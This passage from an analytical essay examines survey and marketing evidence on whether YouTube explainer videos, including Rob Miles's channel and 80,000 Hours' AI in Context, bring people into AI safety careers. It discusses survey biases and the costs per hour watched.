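Bergal gives several reasons to be careful with the numbers. The foundation recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. As with the EA Survey, a group that distributes a survey tends to reach people who credit that group. Respondents may also have had the foundation's grantees in mind because the foundation was asking. Both problems would tend to overstate the importance of funded programmes and understate that of independent video makers. The foundation tries to correct for this when it uses the data, but the published table shows raw counts.

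The results also mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal warns against treating them as a guide to what has the largest effect now. MATS, for example, started as a part-time project run by Stanford students and had only six mentions in 2023, but has since become one of the best-known fellowships in the field. Rational Animations was also new, so people had had little time to watch its films, change their plans and become known to a funder.

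### What the absence of video can mean

The smallest entries in the table have five mentions, or 1.5% of respondents. If the table includes every source with at least five mentions, no video channel had more than four (1.2%). But Bergal presents the table as a list of commonly named influences and doesn't say it is complete, so a channel with five or six mentions could be missing.

The limit applies to each channel separately. If four people named Computerphile, four others named Miles's own channel and four more named Rational Animations, the three channels together would have as many mentions as LessWrong or Bostrom's writing, but none would appear in the table. Sorting the answers by hand could also have hidden some videos, since "Peter Singer" could again mean the TED talk but would fit naturally under Singer's writing.

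Even in a random sample of the field, four mentions among 329 respondents would be compatible with a true share of about 0.3% to 3%. The respondents were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A more basic limit is that each person could give only four answers. Ines would probably list the university group, the fellowship, the friend who invited her and perhaps a mentor. The Computerphile video would come fifth or sixth, or she might not think of it at all. The table would therefore look the same whether half the respondents or none had first heard of AI risk on YouTube and then found something that mattered more to them.

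The format of a question can greatly affect how many people name a source, as with 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 EA Survey, where respondents could tick any number of factors, 58% called it important for getting involved. Here only 20% put it in their top four, about a third as many. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough. But if the format reduced mentions of a video channel by the same proportion, four mentions in 2023 would correspond to about 3–4% of people ticking it on a list. That share would be small but enough to matter in a field with so few people.

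The table is therefore fairly good evidence that, by 2023, few of the people Coefficient Giving knew about would have listed a particular video channel among the four biggest influences on their careers. It provides almost no evidence about first exposure.

### Why the funder still wants more video

In the same post, Bergal names Miles as an example of someone whose content has influenced careers, along with Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom, Ord, Alexander, the journalist Kelsey Piper and 80,000 Hours. All of these except Miles and Piper are in the 2023 table. Bergal also draws on many conversations with people working on AI risk, and those two names may have come from there. This is some evidence that Miles's videos have mattered to people, but Bergal gives no figure for their influence.

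Bergal thinks that a few pieces of content have enormous influence and most reach hardly anyone. Programmes and events are safer because they can do a fair amount of good without being exceptional. If so, a couple of channels should have changed some careers, and the rest should not show up in a survey of a few hundred people.

The 2020 results seem to point the other way. The best of the 34 influences received only about 40 times as many impact points as the worst. Before seeing the results, staff had thought it plausible that a few field-building efforts were more than 100 times as influential as others, so the foundation concluded that influence was spread more evenly than it had thought. But it had chosen the 34 because they were already prominent, which left out the hundreds of forgotten blogs and channels, so the survey couldn't have shown how rare success is.

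Bergal lists high-quality writing and video about AI risk among projects that would be good to start now, especially work that might reach new audiences. Recent successes named in the post include 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both came out after the 2023 survey, so its data can't show whether they have brought anyone into the field. The recommendation is a judgement about what might work next, by someone who has seen many grant applications and their results.

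### What nine people said about their careers

Bergal could not share the survey's written answers, so the post instead has nine people's accounts of how they got into the field and what mattered most. Bergal chose them and calls them "to some extent cherry-picked". All had started relevant work within about the past five years and were already doing something Bergal considered impactful. Two work at Coefficient Giving, and others run or work for projects it funds. Most of the life stories are lightly edited summaries by the AI model Claude, followed by the person's own words about the main influences.

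None of the nine mentions a video as an influence, not even Aric Floyd, who hosts AI in Context. Floyd found GiveWell through Google and EA through an online student summit, then became convinced about AI safety at a workshop in 2022. Floyd gives most of the credit to experienced people in the community who got in touch personally.

Books and online writing come up in five of the stories, but three of those five people leave them out when they say what mattered most. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was handed a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He lists people he looked up to, personal grants, MATS and encouragement from researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area as important influences, but not the book. Gabriel Wu of OpenAI was given Ord's book *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard, but he credits the students there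 who kept pushing him to apply for things. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving found 80,000 Hours through a web search and then read MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, but Brewer lists only friends at Oxford and a summer fellowship.

The other two do credit books they read. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, ranks *The Precipice* second, behind a university EA group, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel fourth. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind starts with the same novel, which he read at 14, then lists a summer programme, the EA group at Cambridge, and a call with 80,000 Hours that made an AI safety career seem worth trying.

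A result of three out of nine hand-picked people can't be generalized to the whole field. But the three accounts show that a source can come early in someone's story and still be missing from their list of main influences. If that happens with a book that takes days to read, it can surely happen with a ten-minute video.

A few of them also guessed what would have happened otherwise. Brewer thought they had started taking AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier because they had friends at Oxford who cared about it, and that this then led to the fellowship. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, a technical AI safety organisation, thought that Harvard's AI safety group had probably made a real difference, and that a conversation at one of its retreats had probably led to his current job.

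Many of the nine came to AI safety through EA. Bergal thinks this was far more common before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. That would make explainer videos more likely to be someone's first contact with AI safety, because viewers can find them without any connection to EA. 80,000 Hours says that projects such as AI in Context are often a person's first introduction to the subject. Neither Bergal nor 80,000 Hours gives figures, and the 2023 survey was too early to measure the change.

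## Two surveys recruited inside the AI safety community, 2021 and 2022

Rethink Priorities found its respondents largely through EA organisations, and Coefficient Giving through advisers and contacts. Both surveys could easily have missed people whose only link to AI safety was a YouTube channel. Two smaller surveys recruited within the AI safety community. The first, run in early 2021 by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people get into the field, apparently reached a good number of Rob Miles's followers, but none of its published questions is about how respondents first heard of AI risk. In 2022 Apart Research did ask this, but it mostly surveyed people who already used the community's forums, and the answers are not public.

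### AI Safety Support's career bottlenecks survey

AI Safety Support advised aspiring researchers one to one and also ran events and a mentorship programme. It ran this survey to learn what was stopping people from working on AI safety. It asked respondents about their current situation, what information they were missing and what would help them, and invited them to write a wish list.

Linda Linsefors, who ran the survey, left the organisation a few months later without analysing the answers. By mid-2021 the organisation had "an unclear future", according to *July 2021*, a Long-Term Future Fund grant report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. The fund paid $25,000 for six months of salary so that JJ Hepburn could keep advising newcomers whatever happened to the organisation.

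*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* later included some of the results, along with results from other surveys. It originally described the respondents as people AI Safety Support had worked with before. Linsefors corrected this in a comment, saying that the organisation had spread the survey "as wide as we could" and had never dealt with most of the respondents. Linsefors estimated that about half of the respondents came from Miles's audience.

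The analysis compares people in industry with people in academia. The question about what would help them has 89 answers from industry and 31 from academia. If each answer is one person, at least 120 people took part, and people in industry outnumbered academics by almost three to one. But on the question about missing information, the figures are 38 for industry and 27 for academia, so either academics were much less likely to skip that question or the figures count something other than people. The analysis gives no separate figure for students, who are probably a large part of any YouTube audience.

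The wish lists suggest that many respondents were still outside the field. One wanted to know how to get into AI safety. Another thought economics had a lot to offer but struggled to see any openings, and others asked for reading lists, a place that advertised jobs, or a chance to work with someone more experienced. Linsefors emailed respondents a long list of suggestions. It covered only the wishes that Linsefors had a useful answer to, so it isn't a fair sample of what people wanted. Linsefors recommended Miles's videos to anyone looking for a good way to explain AI safety to others.

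Linsefors also recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents, somewhere between 20% and 70%, had asked for help that already existed. Someone who asks where to find job advertisements has probably never come across the 80,000 Hours job board, which most people active in EA would know about. These respondents were interested in the subject but not well connected, as one would expect of people who had learned about it by watching videos at home. But nobody has published a comparison between the half of respondents who came from Miles and the rest, so the poorly connected people could have come from somewhere else.

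### How to estimate an audience from timestamps

Linsefors based the estimate on when the responses arrived. Online forms normally record submission times, so the organiser can compare them with the dates on which different people shared the link.

As an invented example, suppose a survey has been getting four responses a day when a YouTuber shares it, and the next three days bring 35, 18 and 9. The organiser would have expected about 12 responses over those days without the YouTuber, so they attribute the other 50 to the YouTuber's audience. If the survey closes with 100 responses, that is half the total. Linsefors may simply have looked at the spreadsheet and noticed a large jump.

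The method works best when announcements are far apart. An organisation spreading a survey as widely as it can will often post it in several places in the same week, so a jump in responses after Miles shared the link could be partly due to a newsletter or forum post, which would make the estimate too high. People who found the link through Miles weeks later would look like background responses, which would make the estimate too low. Linsefors was also writing in a short comment, at least a year and a half after the survey opened.

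"Rob Miles's audience" is also vague, because Linsefors doesn't say whether the link went out in a video, on social media or in a chat group. People in a chat group about AI safety would be far more committed than the average viewer, and some of them might hardly watch the videos.

Even perfect timestamps would only show where people found the survey. A software engineer who read *Superintelligence* in 2015 and subscribed to Miles in 2019 would count towards Miles's half, although the book came first. So would a daily LessWrong reader who would otherwise have seen the survey there the next morning. Asking respondents where they found the survey would have removed the guesswork about timing, but learning how they discovered AI safety would have required a second question.

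The true share might well have been a third or two-thirds, but either would mean that dozens of Miles's followers answered.

### Interest in a career and entry into the field

Of the 120 people who filled in the form about obstacles to an AI safety career, half (60) were Miles's followers. In the 2020 EA Survey, only 17 of 1,912 people wrote in YouTube as the place where they had first heard of EA. The two numbers measure different things, but they suggest that video viewers are much easier to find when someone they follow sends them the link. At least some of Miles's followers were thinking about working on AI safety, so they were probably not watching his videos purely for entertainment.

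The 60 respondents were also a tiny part of that audience. Miles's channel had 145,000 subscribers in late 2023. Even if it had only half as many in early 2021, the respondents would have been fewer than one in a thousand. Many others may have been interested but not seen the survey or not wanted to fill it in, so 60 is a minimum for the number of interested people.

It is unknown how many of the 60 went on to work in AI safety. If one in ten did, that would be six people, or about 1.5% of the roughly 400 full-time workers in the field in 2022. If half did, it would be 30 people, or 7.5%, which would make Miles's audience an important source of recruits. The published data don't favour either figure. The survey also can't be used to estimate what share of the field came from videos, because the proportion of respondents from Miles's audience depended on who happened to share the link. If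 Miles hadn't shared it, that proportion might have been close to zero, even though the same people would have been working in AI safety.

The survey has one advantage over Coefficient Giving's surveys, which looked for people who were already in the field or seemed likely to enter it. AI Safety Support reached many people before they had made any progress toward a career in the field, presumably including some who later gave up. The survey therefore largely avoided selecting on the outcome, and it could have been the start of a follow-up study, which this subject lacks. Linsefors had email addresses for at least some of the respondents. Whoever still has the data could write to them, ask what they do now, and compare those who responded just after Miles shared the link with those who responded at other times.

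Such a follow-up would estimate how many interested viewers ended up in the field, and nobody seems to have tried it. People who had found a job in AI safety would be more likely to reply, though, and Linsefors's email may itself have helped some respondents by telling them about research programmes and grants. The follow-up also couldn't show what would have happened to Miles's followers without the videos.

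### Apart Research's survey and the trouble with "first"

Apart Research, which also runs AI safety hackathons, addressed the question that AI Safety Support had left out. Esben Kran and a co-author wrote a five-to-ten-minute survey for people in the EA and rationality communities, whether or not they thought AI safety was important. The idea came from an article and a discussion about how people had first learned about AI safety.

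Kran announced the survey on LessWrong in *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*. The survey was meant to compare each person's first exposure and first impressions with the arguments they now found convincing. This could have shown, for instance, whether people who started with a video were now more or less worried than those who started with a book. The authors shared the form on the EA Forum, in a Facebook group for discussing AI safety and elsewhere, and expected about 100 responses. They planned a later survey of people outside these communities to help with outreach.

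This was a sensible way to get answers quickly, but it probably missed viewers of Miles or Computerphile who had never joined a forum or a Facebook group. One supporter of the project also pointed out that people working on AI safety have less time for surveys than others. The sample therefore probably contained many forum readers and perhaps few professionals.

Several LessWrong users complained about the form. One asked why such a long survey was worth their time, and filled it in after Kran added an explanation of its purpose. This user then objected, among other things, that one question counted books, articles, forum posts, films and podcasts about AI safety together, so a forum post counted as much as a book. The user didn't know when they had passed 100 and chose the highest option.

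Another user gave up on the form because several of the compulsory questions were ambiguous or had no good answer, including one about when the user had first heard of AI safety. The user had learned about the subject gradually, with no clear starting point. They had grown up on science fiction, including *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story in which robots protect people so thoroughly that nobody is free to do anything, and they weren't sure whether that counted as hearing of AI safety.

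The story probably didn't count as exposure to AI safety under the survey's definition, which covered technical research, strategy, policy and governance. But it could be where someone first encountered the idea that a machine might cause a disaster by following its instructions. A person who read it at 12 and watched a Miles video at 20 could reasonably give either as their first exposure, depending on whether they thought the question was about the risk or the field.

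Kran replied that the subjectivity was deliberate, and that a survey of the general public would have the same difficulty. The form warned that some questions were "designed to be inherently ambiguous". The user answered, "One person's feature is another person's selection bias", because people who refuse to give an answer they think is wrong will drop out.

The user had a point, and the bias could particularly affect the results for video. People who remember a single striking video can answer straight away, while those who absorbed the subject from novels, friends and years of forum posts are more likely to guess or close the form. The survey would then overstate the influence of sources that people take in at one sitting. It could also understate it, because people forget videos they saw long ago. An "I don't remember" option would have kept more of these people in the sample, and it would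 have been useful to know how many chose it.

Kran later apologised for being too defensive. The authors had tested the form on three or four people before releasing it. They now revised it to let respondents describe their occupation in their own words, tick the learning tasks they had completed instead of counting what they had read, and rate each AI problem separately instead of ranking them all. The form still required an answer to "Which year did you first hear about AI safety?" The co-author then posted a revised version on the EA Forum and told people who had completed an earlier one that they needn't do it again, so the final data must mix answers to different versions of some questions.

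### The unpublished answers

Apart Research promised to publish the results on LessWrong and the EA Forum, but no results appear to be public. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, Apart offered to share several anonymised data sets privately. One was an in-depth survey of 70 people about arguments for AI risk, which the comment summed up as "what converted you". This is probably the same survey, with somewhat fewer responses than Apart had hoped for.

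Seventy answers would give only a rough estimate of the share of people who first heard of AI safety from a video. If seven people had, the estimate would be 10%, but even in a random sample the true share could be from about 5% to 19%. The data would still be worth publishing, because the question was about AI safety itself, whereas the EA Survey asks how people heard of EA.

Apart did eventually release the results of another survey it had offered in the same comment, about what people found frustrating in AI safety. One complaint, recorded in April 2022, was that persuading people to join the field in one-to-one conversations was fairly easy but didn't scale. The suggested remedy was YouTube channels to point people to, such as Miles's.

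## 80,000 Hours: user surveys, YouTube sponsorships and the AI in Context channel

80,000 Hours ranks near the top of both the EA Survey and Coefficient Giving's 2023 results. It also surveys its own users, has paid YouTubers to advertise it, and makes its own videos about AI risk, so it is better placed than almost anyone to track people from watching a video to getting a job. It has published evidence about several of the steps in between, but none that connects them.

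The charity takes its name from the number of hours in an average working life. It advises people and suggests candidates to employers. In a review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that since early 2025 it has focused on helping people work on the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. When it announced the change, it acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. All its published user surveys predate the change, so they describe people who came to a general careers charity, some of whom cared mainly about climate change or global poverty.

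### Counting career changes

In its first impact survey, 80,000 Hours (2014) asked whether engaging with the charity had "caused you to significantly change your career plans", and urged people to be brutally honest. Of the 205 who answered, 66 (32%) said yes. Most then briefly described their plans before and after. Staff read these answers and decided which changes were significant. They described this as a judgement call and liable to bias.

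The second survey ran from November 2014 to March 2015 and offered a $200 prize to one respondent. It drew 218 responses, and 85 people answered yes, according to 80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015). Staff removed 13 people they had already counted the year before, leaving 72 to check against their criteria. Five of those 13 seemed to have changed their plans a second time.

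The word "caused" in that title depends on users' guesses about what they would have done otherwise. It is also easier to report a changed plan than a changed job, and some of the people who said yes in 2014 presumably never took the job they had in mind.

80,000 Hours later scored plan changes by how much good it expected from them, so that one change could count for 10 and another for 0.1. In 2019 it replaced that system with two measures, one of which used detailed case studies to estimate how much valuable work each change had added. The staff member then responsible for evaluation listed several problems with this estimate. It lagged by years and took hundreds of hours to compile, and raters often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier scores. Most of the cases also came from conversations with the charity's staff, and people may be reluctant to tell staff that the advice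 made no difference.

The other measure was the "criteria-based plan change". It counted people who reported that they had taken a different job or graduate course, and that there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours.

In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 of 2,138 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their social impact, and 26 said it had reduced it. Of the 1,021, staff identified 266 who met the criteria. If all 266 had put the chance that 80,000 Hours changed their career at exactly 30%, the expected number of changed careers would be about 80. If all had been certain, it would be 266. Staff rated 19 of the cases as especially impressive and another 69 as moderately so, based on how much difference 80,000 Hours had made and how promising the new career was.

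The 266 worked on a variety of problems, so the figure does not measure how many people entered AI safety. People also disagree about which AI jobs should count as a success. When 80,000 Hours launched its video channel, one reader of the launch post asked why its job board still listed jobs in AGI development. If a viewer learned about AI risk from a video and then joined an AI company to build more capable systems, that would count as a career change, but many people in AI safety would consider it harmful.

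80,000 Hours has firmer numbers for the last steps before a job. Its *Half-year update* (2026) reports that it learned of about 181 new placements by surveying 91 organisations about its job board. For its headhunting service it uses a stricter test, counting only hires whom the employer wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. These people would probably not have got those jobs without the search. By mid-2025 it knew of 15 such hires that year, according to its 2025 review.

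A source's influence is much easier to establish if the person encountered it a month before getting the job rather than five years before. A headhunter can ask the employer, who remembers, but the maker of a video would have to find the viewer years later and rely on the viewer's memory. Even the database used by 80,000 Hours' headhunters, which has more than 16,000 candidates, never included roughly half the people whom employers eventually hired for the roles the headhunters were trying to fill, according to De Santis in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (2026).

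### Who answered in 2022

Anyone who had ever interacted with 80,000 Hours could take the 2022 survey. It took about 20 minutes, and people could skip questions. Most questions in the charity's user surveys have been about its own material. In *80,000 Hours user survey closes this Sunday*, Koehler (2020) invited people to say whether an article or podcast episode had affected them, or whether they had explored a career option they otherwise wouldn't have.

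80,000 Hours advertised the 2022 survey three times in its newsletter and twice on its podcast. Its summary of the results also lists website banners, an EA Forum post, Facebook groups, and advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. Staff sent targeted emails to people including everyone who had received career advice, some rejected applicants, people whose plan changes the charity had already rated, and people known to have found a job with its help. Team leaders wrote personally to people whom their programmes had influenced.

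This was a good way to find as many career changes as possible, so the 266 are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the total. Because the charity went looking for its successes, the results are a poor measure of how often 80,000 Hours changes a career. About half of respondents reported a positive effect, but little can be inferred from that about the half a million or so people who now subscribe to its newsletter.

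The survey included a question about how people had first heard of 80,000 Hours, but many respondents missed it, possibly because of a software fault. Of those who answered, 12% had heard of it through a blog or website related to EA and 8% through a local EA group. The form also wrongly recorded 2011 for anyone who left blank the question about when they had first engaged with the charity, so staff had to discard every answer of 2011, including the true ones.

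More people answered a question about how they first heard of EA. Of these, 61% already knew of EA when they came across 80,000 Hours, 5% learned of it through a local or university group, and 4% through LessWrong. Another 14% chose "other" and wrote in an answer. The staff member who summarized the survey had only skimmed these answers, but thought the most common ones included sponsored mentions of 80,000 Hours by YouTubers and newsletter writers. Respondents named Ali Abdaal, Tim Ferriss and Tom Scott. Newspaper articles, Sam Harris's podcast and Peter Singer also seemed to be common answers.

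Sponsorships accounted for at most 14% of respondents' first exposures to EA, and the true share must have been well below that, because the 14% also included other sources. Even a few per cent would be notable, since 80,000 Hours had only begun sponsoring YouTubers on a large scale that year. However, the sponsorships were designed to produce newsletter subscribers, who were more likely to see the survey because the newsletter carried it three times. Harris's listeners were also more likely to see it, because one of the Reddit audiences that the charity advertised to was a forum for his fans.

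There appears to be no public table showing how the 266 people with criteria-based plan changes first found 80,000 Hours, though one would be useful. The faulty question may have drawn too few answers for such a table.

### Paid mentions on YouTube

Until 2022, 80,000 Hours spent little on advertising. Time spent on the charity's website fell by 20% in 2021, then rose by 38% in 2022 after it invested more in marketing (80,000 Hours, 2023). Bella Forristal, who ran the marketing programme, reports in *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* (2023) that spending rose from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022. Of the 2022 total, $910,000 went to video makers, podcasters and newsletter writers for sponsored mentions, $338,000 to digital advertisements, and $1.04 million to free books for people who joined the newsletter.

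A sponsored mention is a short advertisement that the YouTuber reads out during a video. In Tom Scott's, transcribed in *Nice 1min 80,000 Hours ad on YouTube video*, he described 80,000 Hours' research and job board, then told viewers who weren't sure what career to pursue that the charity would send them a career guide. According to 80,000 Hours' *Which YouTube channels do you watch*, the charity also sponsored popular channels on science and other subjects, including Kurzgesagt, Veritasium, PBS Spacetime and the chess channel Gotham Chess, and chose channels partly by asking people in the EA community what they watched. Someone who first heard of 80,000 Hours in a chess video and followed the link would have come across its case for working on AI only later, in the guide or on the website.

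The YouTube sponsorships were the biggest single source of growth in 2022, and one of them brought in around 18,000 newsletter subscribers. In total, 167,000 people subscribed from all sources that year, up from 30,000 in 2021. Total marketing spending, including free books, was about $16 per new subscriber.

Whether $16 per subscriber is cheap depends on how many subscribers go on to change careers. Each career change would cost $16,000 if one in 1,000 subscribers made one, and $160,000 if one in 10,000 did. In early 2023 nobody could know which figure was closer, because people who change careers through 80,000 Hours take about two years on average from first hearing of it. People who arrived through paid outreach were less inclined to follow the charity's advice than people who found it in other ways, by almost every measure it had. Forristal had allowed for this and still expected the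 spending to be worthwhile.

Part of that confidence came from an earlier test. In 2017 the charity ran a few social media advertisements, and 18 months later it counted 70 people who had first found it through them and whose career plans had since changed "in any way" because of the charity. At least one had moved into a career that staff were especially excited about. Hardly any other evidence on this subject starts from how people first arrived and looks at what they did later. But Forristal didn't say how many people had arrived through the advertisements, so there is no rate to compare with other results. "In any way" is also a much weaker criterion than the "significantly" of the 2014 survey.

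Over the next two and a half years, up to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent another $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. Including the sponsorships and digital advertisements of 2022, the total was about $6 million. In the second quarter of 2025 it analysed the results and concluded that the advertisements weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It kept the book giveaway but decided to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and shift towards material that people find without advertising, starting with video.

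Only the conclusion of that analysis is public. The 2025 review gives no cost per promising user, no definition of "promising", and no target that the advertisements missed. It also doesn't separate YouTube sponsorships from social media advertisements, so one may have done much better than the other. The review describes the results over the period as generally strong and, on average, at or above expectations. The most likely explanation is that those expectations were about sign-ups, while the later analysis looked at what kind of people had signed up, but this isn't stated in the review.

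The charity's published statistics give a rough idea of what changed as its audience grew:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers at end of year | 179,337 | 279,037 | 562,535 |
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Hours spent on the website | 108,737 | 119,649 | 157,239 |
| Minutes per visit | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Applications for career advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |

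Between 2020 and 2024 the number of subscribers more than tripled, but time spent on the website rose by only 45%. This fits Forristal's warning about less interested newcomers. Some of the decline in minutes per visit could be artificial, because the charity leaves most time from paid marketing out of its total engagement figures and may do the same here. Applications for advice rose tenfold, which suggests the opposite. However, the charity doesn't say how many applicants came from an advertisement, and many of the extra applicants must have been turned away, since the number of advice calls hardly changed after 2022.

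In the second half of 2025, subscriber growth slowed and website visits fell, and 80,000 Hours attributed both mainly to the reduced spending. If the analysis was right, few of the missing visitors would have changed careers. The charity should be able to test this in the next few years by checking whether career changes also drop.

The result suggests that one-minute mentions in other people's videos are a poor way to recruit. It is weaker evidence about explainer media, because the mentions advertised a careers service and didn't explain AI risk. 80,000 Hours evidently saw a difference too, since it was hiring people to make its own videos while cutting the sponsorships.

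### AI in Context

80,000 Hours decided in mid-2024 to start a video programme, encouraged by some earlier videos about pressing problems and by a general shift from reading to watching. Chana Messinger became head of video in February 2025, and Aric Floyd joined as presenter. The channel, AI in Context, launched that July. Messinger and Floyd wrote in the launch announcement, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (2025), that they wanted to inform, entertain and energise people about the risks of transformative AI and what they could do about them. The charity's 2025 review lists career changes first among the programme's aims, followed by raising the status of the ideas and motivating people to act.

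The first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, tells the story of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon escape human control. The team chose a story because it thought this would give people who had never heard of 80,000 Hours a reason to watch, whereas a direct argument for existential risk might need more trust. A reader of the launch post disagreed, with the intuition that a series of specific predictions needs more trust than an argument that states its assumptions. The second video is about the day in July 2025 when Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began calling itself MechaHitler.

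Messinger published the costs and results of both videos on 24 December 2025, in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*. The last two rows of the table are calculated from Messinger's figures, as explained below.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
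| New channel subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| Total cost including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per equivalent hour of reading, if an hour watched is worth 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| The same, if it is worth 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

Staff time is the larger part of the cost. Messinger estimated about 450 hours for the first video and assumed the same for the second. The totals imply a rate of about $244 an hour, well above most salaries, so they probably include overheads or some allowance for what staff could have done instead. The rounded figures for the second video give $0.42 per hour watched, slightly more than the published $0.39. Neither point matters much compared with the uncertainty about what an hour of watching is worth.

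The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. With that many views, and the actual average of about nine minutes per view, each hour watched would have cost between $20 and $68. The $0.11 figure is therefore the result of a hit, which Bergal would expect to be rare. Both videos succeeded, which is encouraging, but Messinger considers the first a special case. In the weeks after the second video came out, the first still got more views on most days.

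Most of these viewers were probably new to 80,000 Hours. The charity announced the first video in its newsletter, which went to about 500,000 people, and many of the earliest viewers came from there. But even if every recipient had watched it once, they would account for less than 6% of the views. The other viewers came later, through YouTube, and were more likely to click on the video than the newsletter readers had been. The video may not have been their first exposure to AI risk, since the subject was often in the news by mid-2025 and some viewers would have seen Rob Miles or Computerphile, where both Messinger and Floyd have appeared as guests.

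If the average viewing covers 29% of a video, at most 29% of viewings can have been complete. The true share is lower because many people watch part of the video, so only a minority saw any suggestion in the closing minutes about what to do next.

### The value of an hour of watching

To compare video with its other work, the charity has to decide how much an hour of watching is worth relative to an hour of reading its website. Messinger thought reasonable estimates ran from one-third to one-three-hundredth. Viewers are less likely than readers to be people the charity wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention. But they are less likely to have found 80,000 Hours on their own, which makes each suitable viewer more valuable.

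Dividing the cost of an hour watched by its value relative to an hour of reading gives the cost of the equivalent of one hour of reading. For the first video, that is $0.33 ($0.11 ÷ 1/3) at the favourable end of the range and $33 ($0.11 ÷ 1/300) at the other. People spent about 157,000 hours on the charity's website in 2024, so the 1.4 million hours spent watching the first video were equivalent to about three years of website use at the 2024 rate on the favourable estimate, or about eleven days on the unfavourable one.

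Messinger wrote that even at 1/300, the cost would be towards the lower end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile for its programmes. The retrospective doesn't give the other programmes' costs, but Vasco Grilo, a reader of the 2025 review, supplied a rough comparison. He divided the charity's whole budget by all the hours people had spent with its material, which came to $14.90 an hour in 2022 and $18.00 in 2024. Compared with the 2024 figure, the first video is more cost-effective if an hour of watching is worth more than about 1/164 of an hour of reading. The threshold for the second video is much higher, at about 1/46.

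Grilo's figures make the videos look somewhat better than they should. The budget also pays for career advice and the job board, whose users' time isn't counted in the hours, so the website and podcast alone must cost less than $18 an hour. An hour of podcast also may not be worth an hour of reading. Still, the calculation shows that the case for video depends on which value is right. Both videos were good value for money if it is 1/10, but neither beats the charity's average if it is 1/200. The range of 1/3 to 1/300 includes both, and measuring more views won't narrow it.

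One way to narrow it would be to count how many viewers take a step that readers also take. As an invented example, if 80,000 Hours received one application for career advice per 100 hours of reading and one per 5,000 hours of watching, an hour watched would be worth 1/50 of an hour read, assuming the applicants were equally promising. The 1.4 million hours would then have produced 280 applications, a noticeable number for a charity that gets about 9,000 a year. 80,000 Hours already records applications and could ask applicants how they found it.

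### Evidence on what viewers did next

The team tracked views and hours, Messinger wrote, but "we don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". It also wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but wasn't sure what it wanted them to do. Success is even harder to measure when a team hasn't decided whether it wants job applications, conversations with friends or letters to politicians.

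Most of the feedback in the retrospective is about the videos' quality. Hank Green, a popular science YouTuber, urged his followers to watch the second video twice. Two people on the messaging system of Constellation, a centre for AI safety work, said the first video was the one thing they would recommend to a friend who wanted to understand AI risk. Such recommendations could do a lot to help someone enter the field, but they come from people who are already in it.

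The writer Matt Reardon objected mainly that the first video didn't make an argument. Another reader thought it left out important caveats about how much the scenario rested on its authors' own judgement. If they are right, some viewers would have come away alarmed but unable to explain why, and would still have needed a book, a course or a university group before they could consider a career in AI safety.

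A reader who worked at Animal Charity Evaluators asked what the team was "evaluating for". The reader said that many animal advocates want more documentaries, but there is no clear evidence that these are a cost-effective way to help animals. The reader thought the figures in the retrospective looked great if the goal was awareness, but said that if it was public discussion or political action, the team should design the videos and closing appeals for that and measure it. Messinger largely agreed, writing that "we don't know how much impact we're having" and calling this the team's biggest open question. Messinger hoped to have clarity within a quarter or two, by about the middle of 2026, and to share it.

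No such evaluation appears to be public as of early December 2026. The team's publications since then have been about making and promoting the videos. A third video came out in early 2026, based on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to its launch post, the first two had only approached the central message indirectly, and the team now wanted to present a complete argument for why humans might lose control of AI. The team also tried harder to make the next steps clear, and built a new web page for viewers who want more background, more skills or a list of opportunities. One commenter thought the video seemed too technical for the general public, and asked who the intended audience was and whether the team had tested the script on any of them.

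The team runs careful experiments on what makes people click. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* (2026), it makes dozens of thumbnails (the still images that advertise a video) for each release, most of them after launch, and YouTube shows different ones to different people for about six hours at a time. These tests can increase views, and perhaps indirectly the number of people who change careers. But a thumbnail that attracts twice as many viewers may attract less suitable ones, as the charity found with its advertisements.

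The video programme has grown. By May 2026, its first two videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views respectively. That month, 80,000 Hours advertised several more jobs on the video team and reported that the second video had won a Webby, an award for internet media. In August, the charity advertised a job on its podcast team whose duties would include evaluating the impact of interview episodes.

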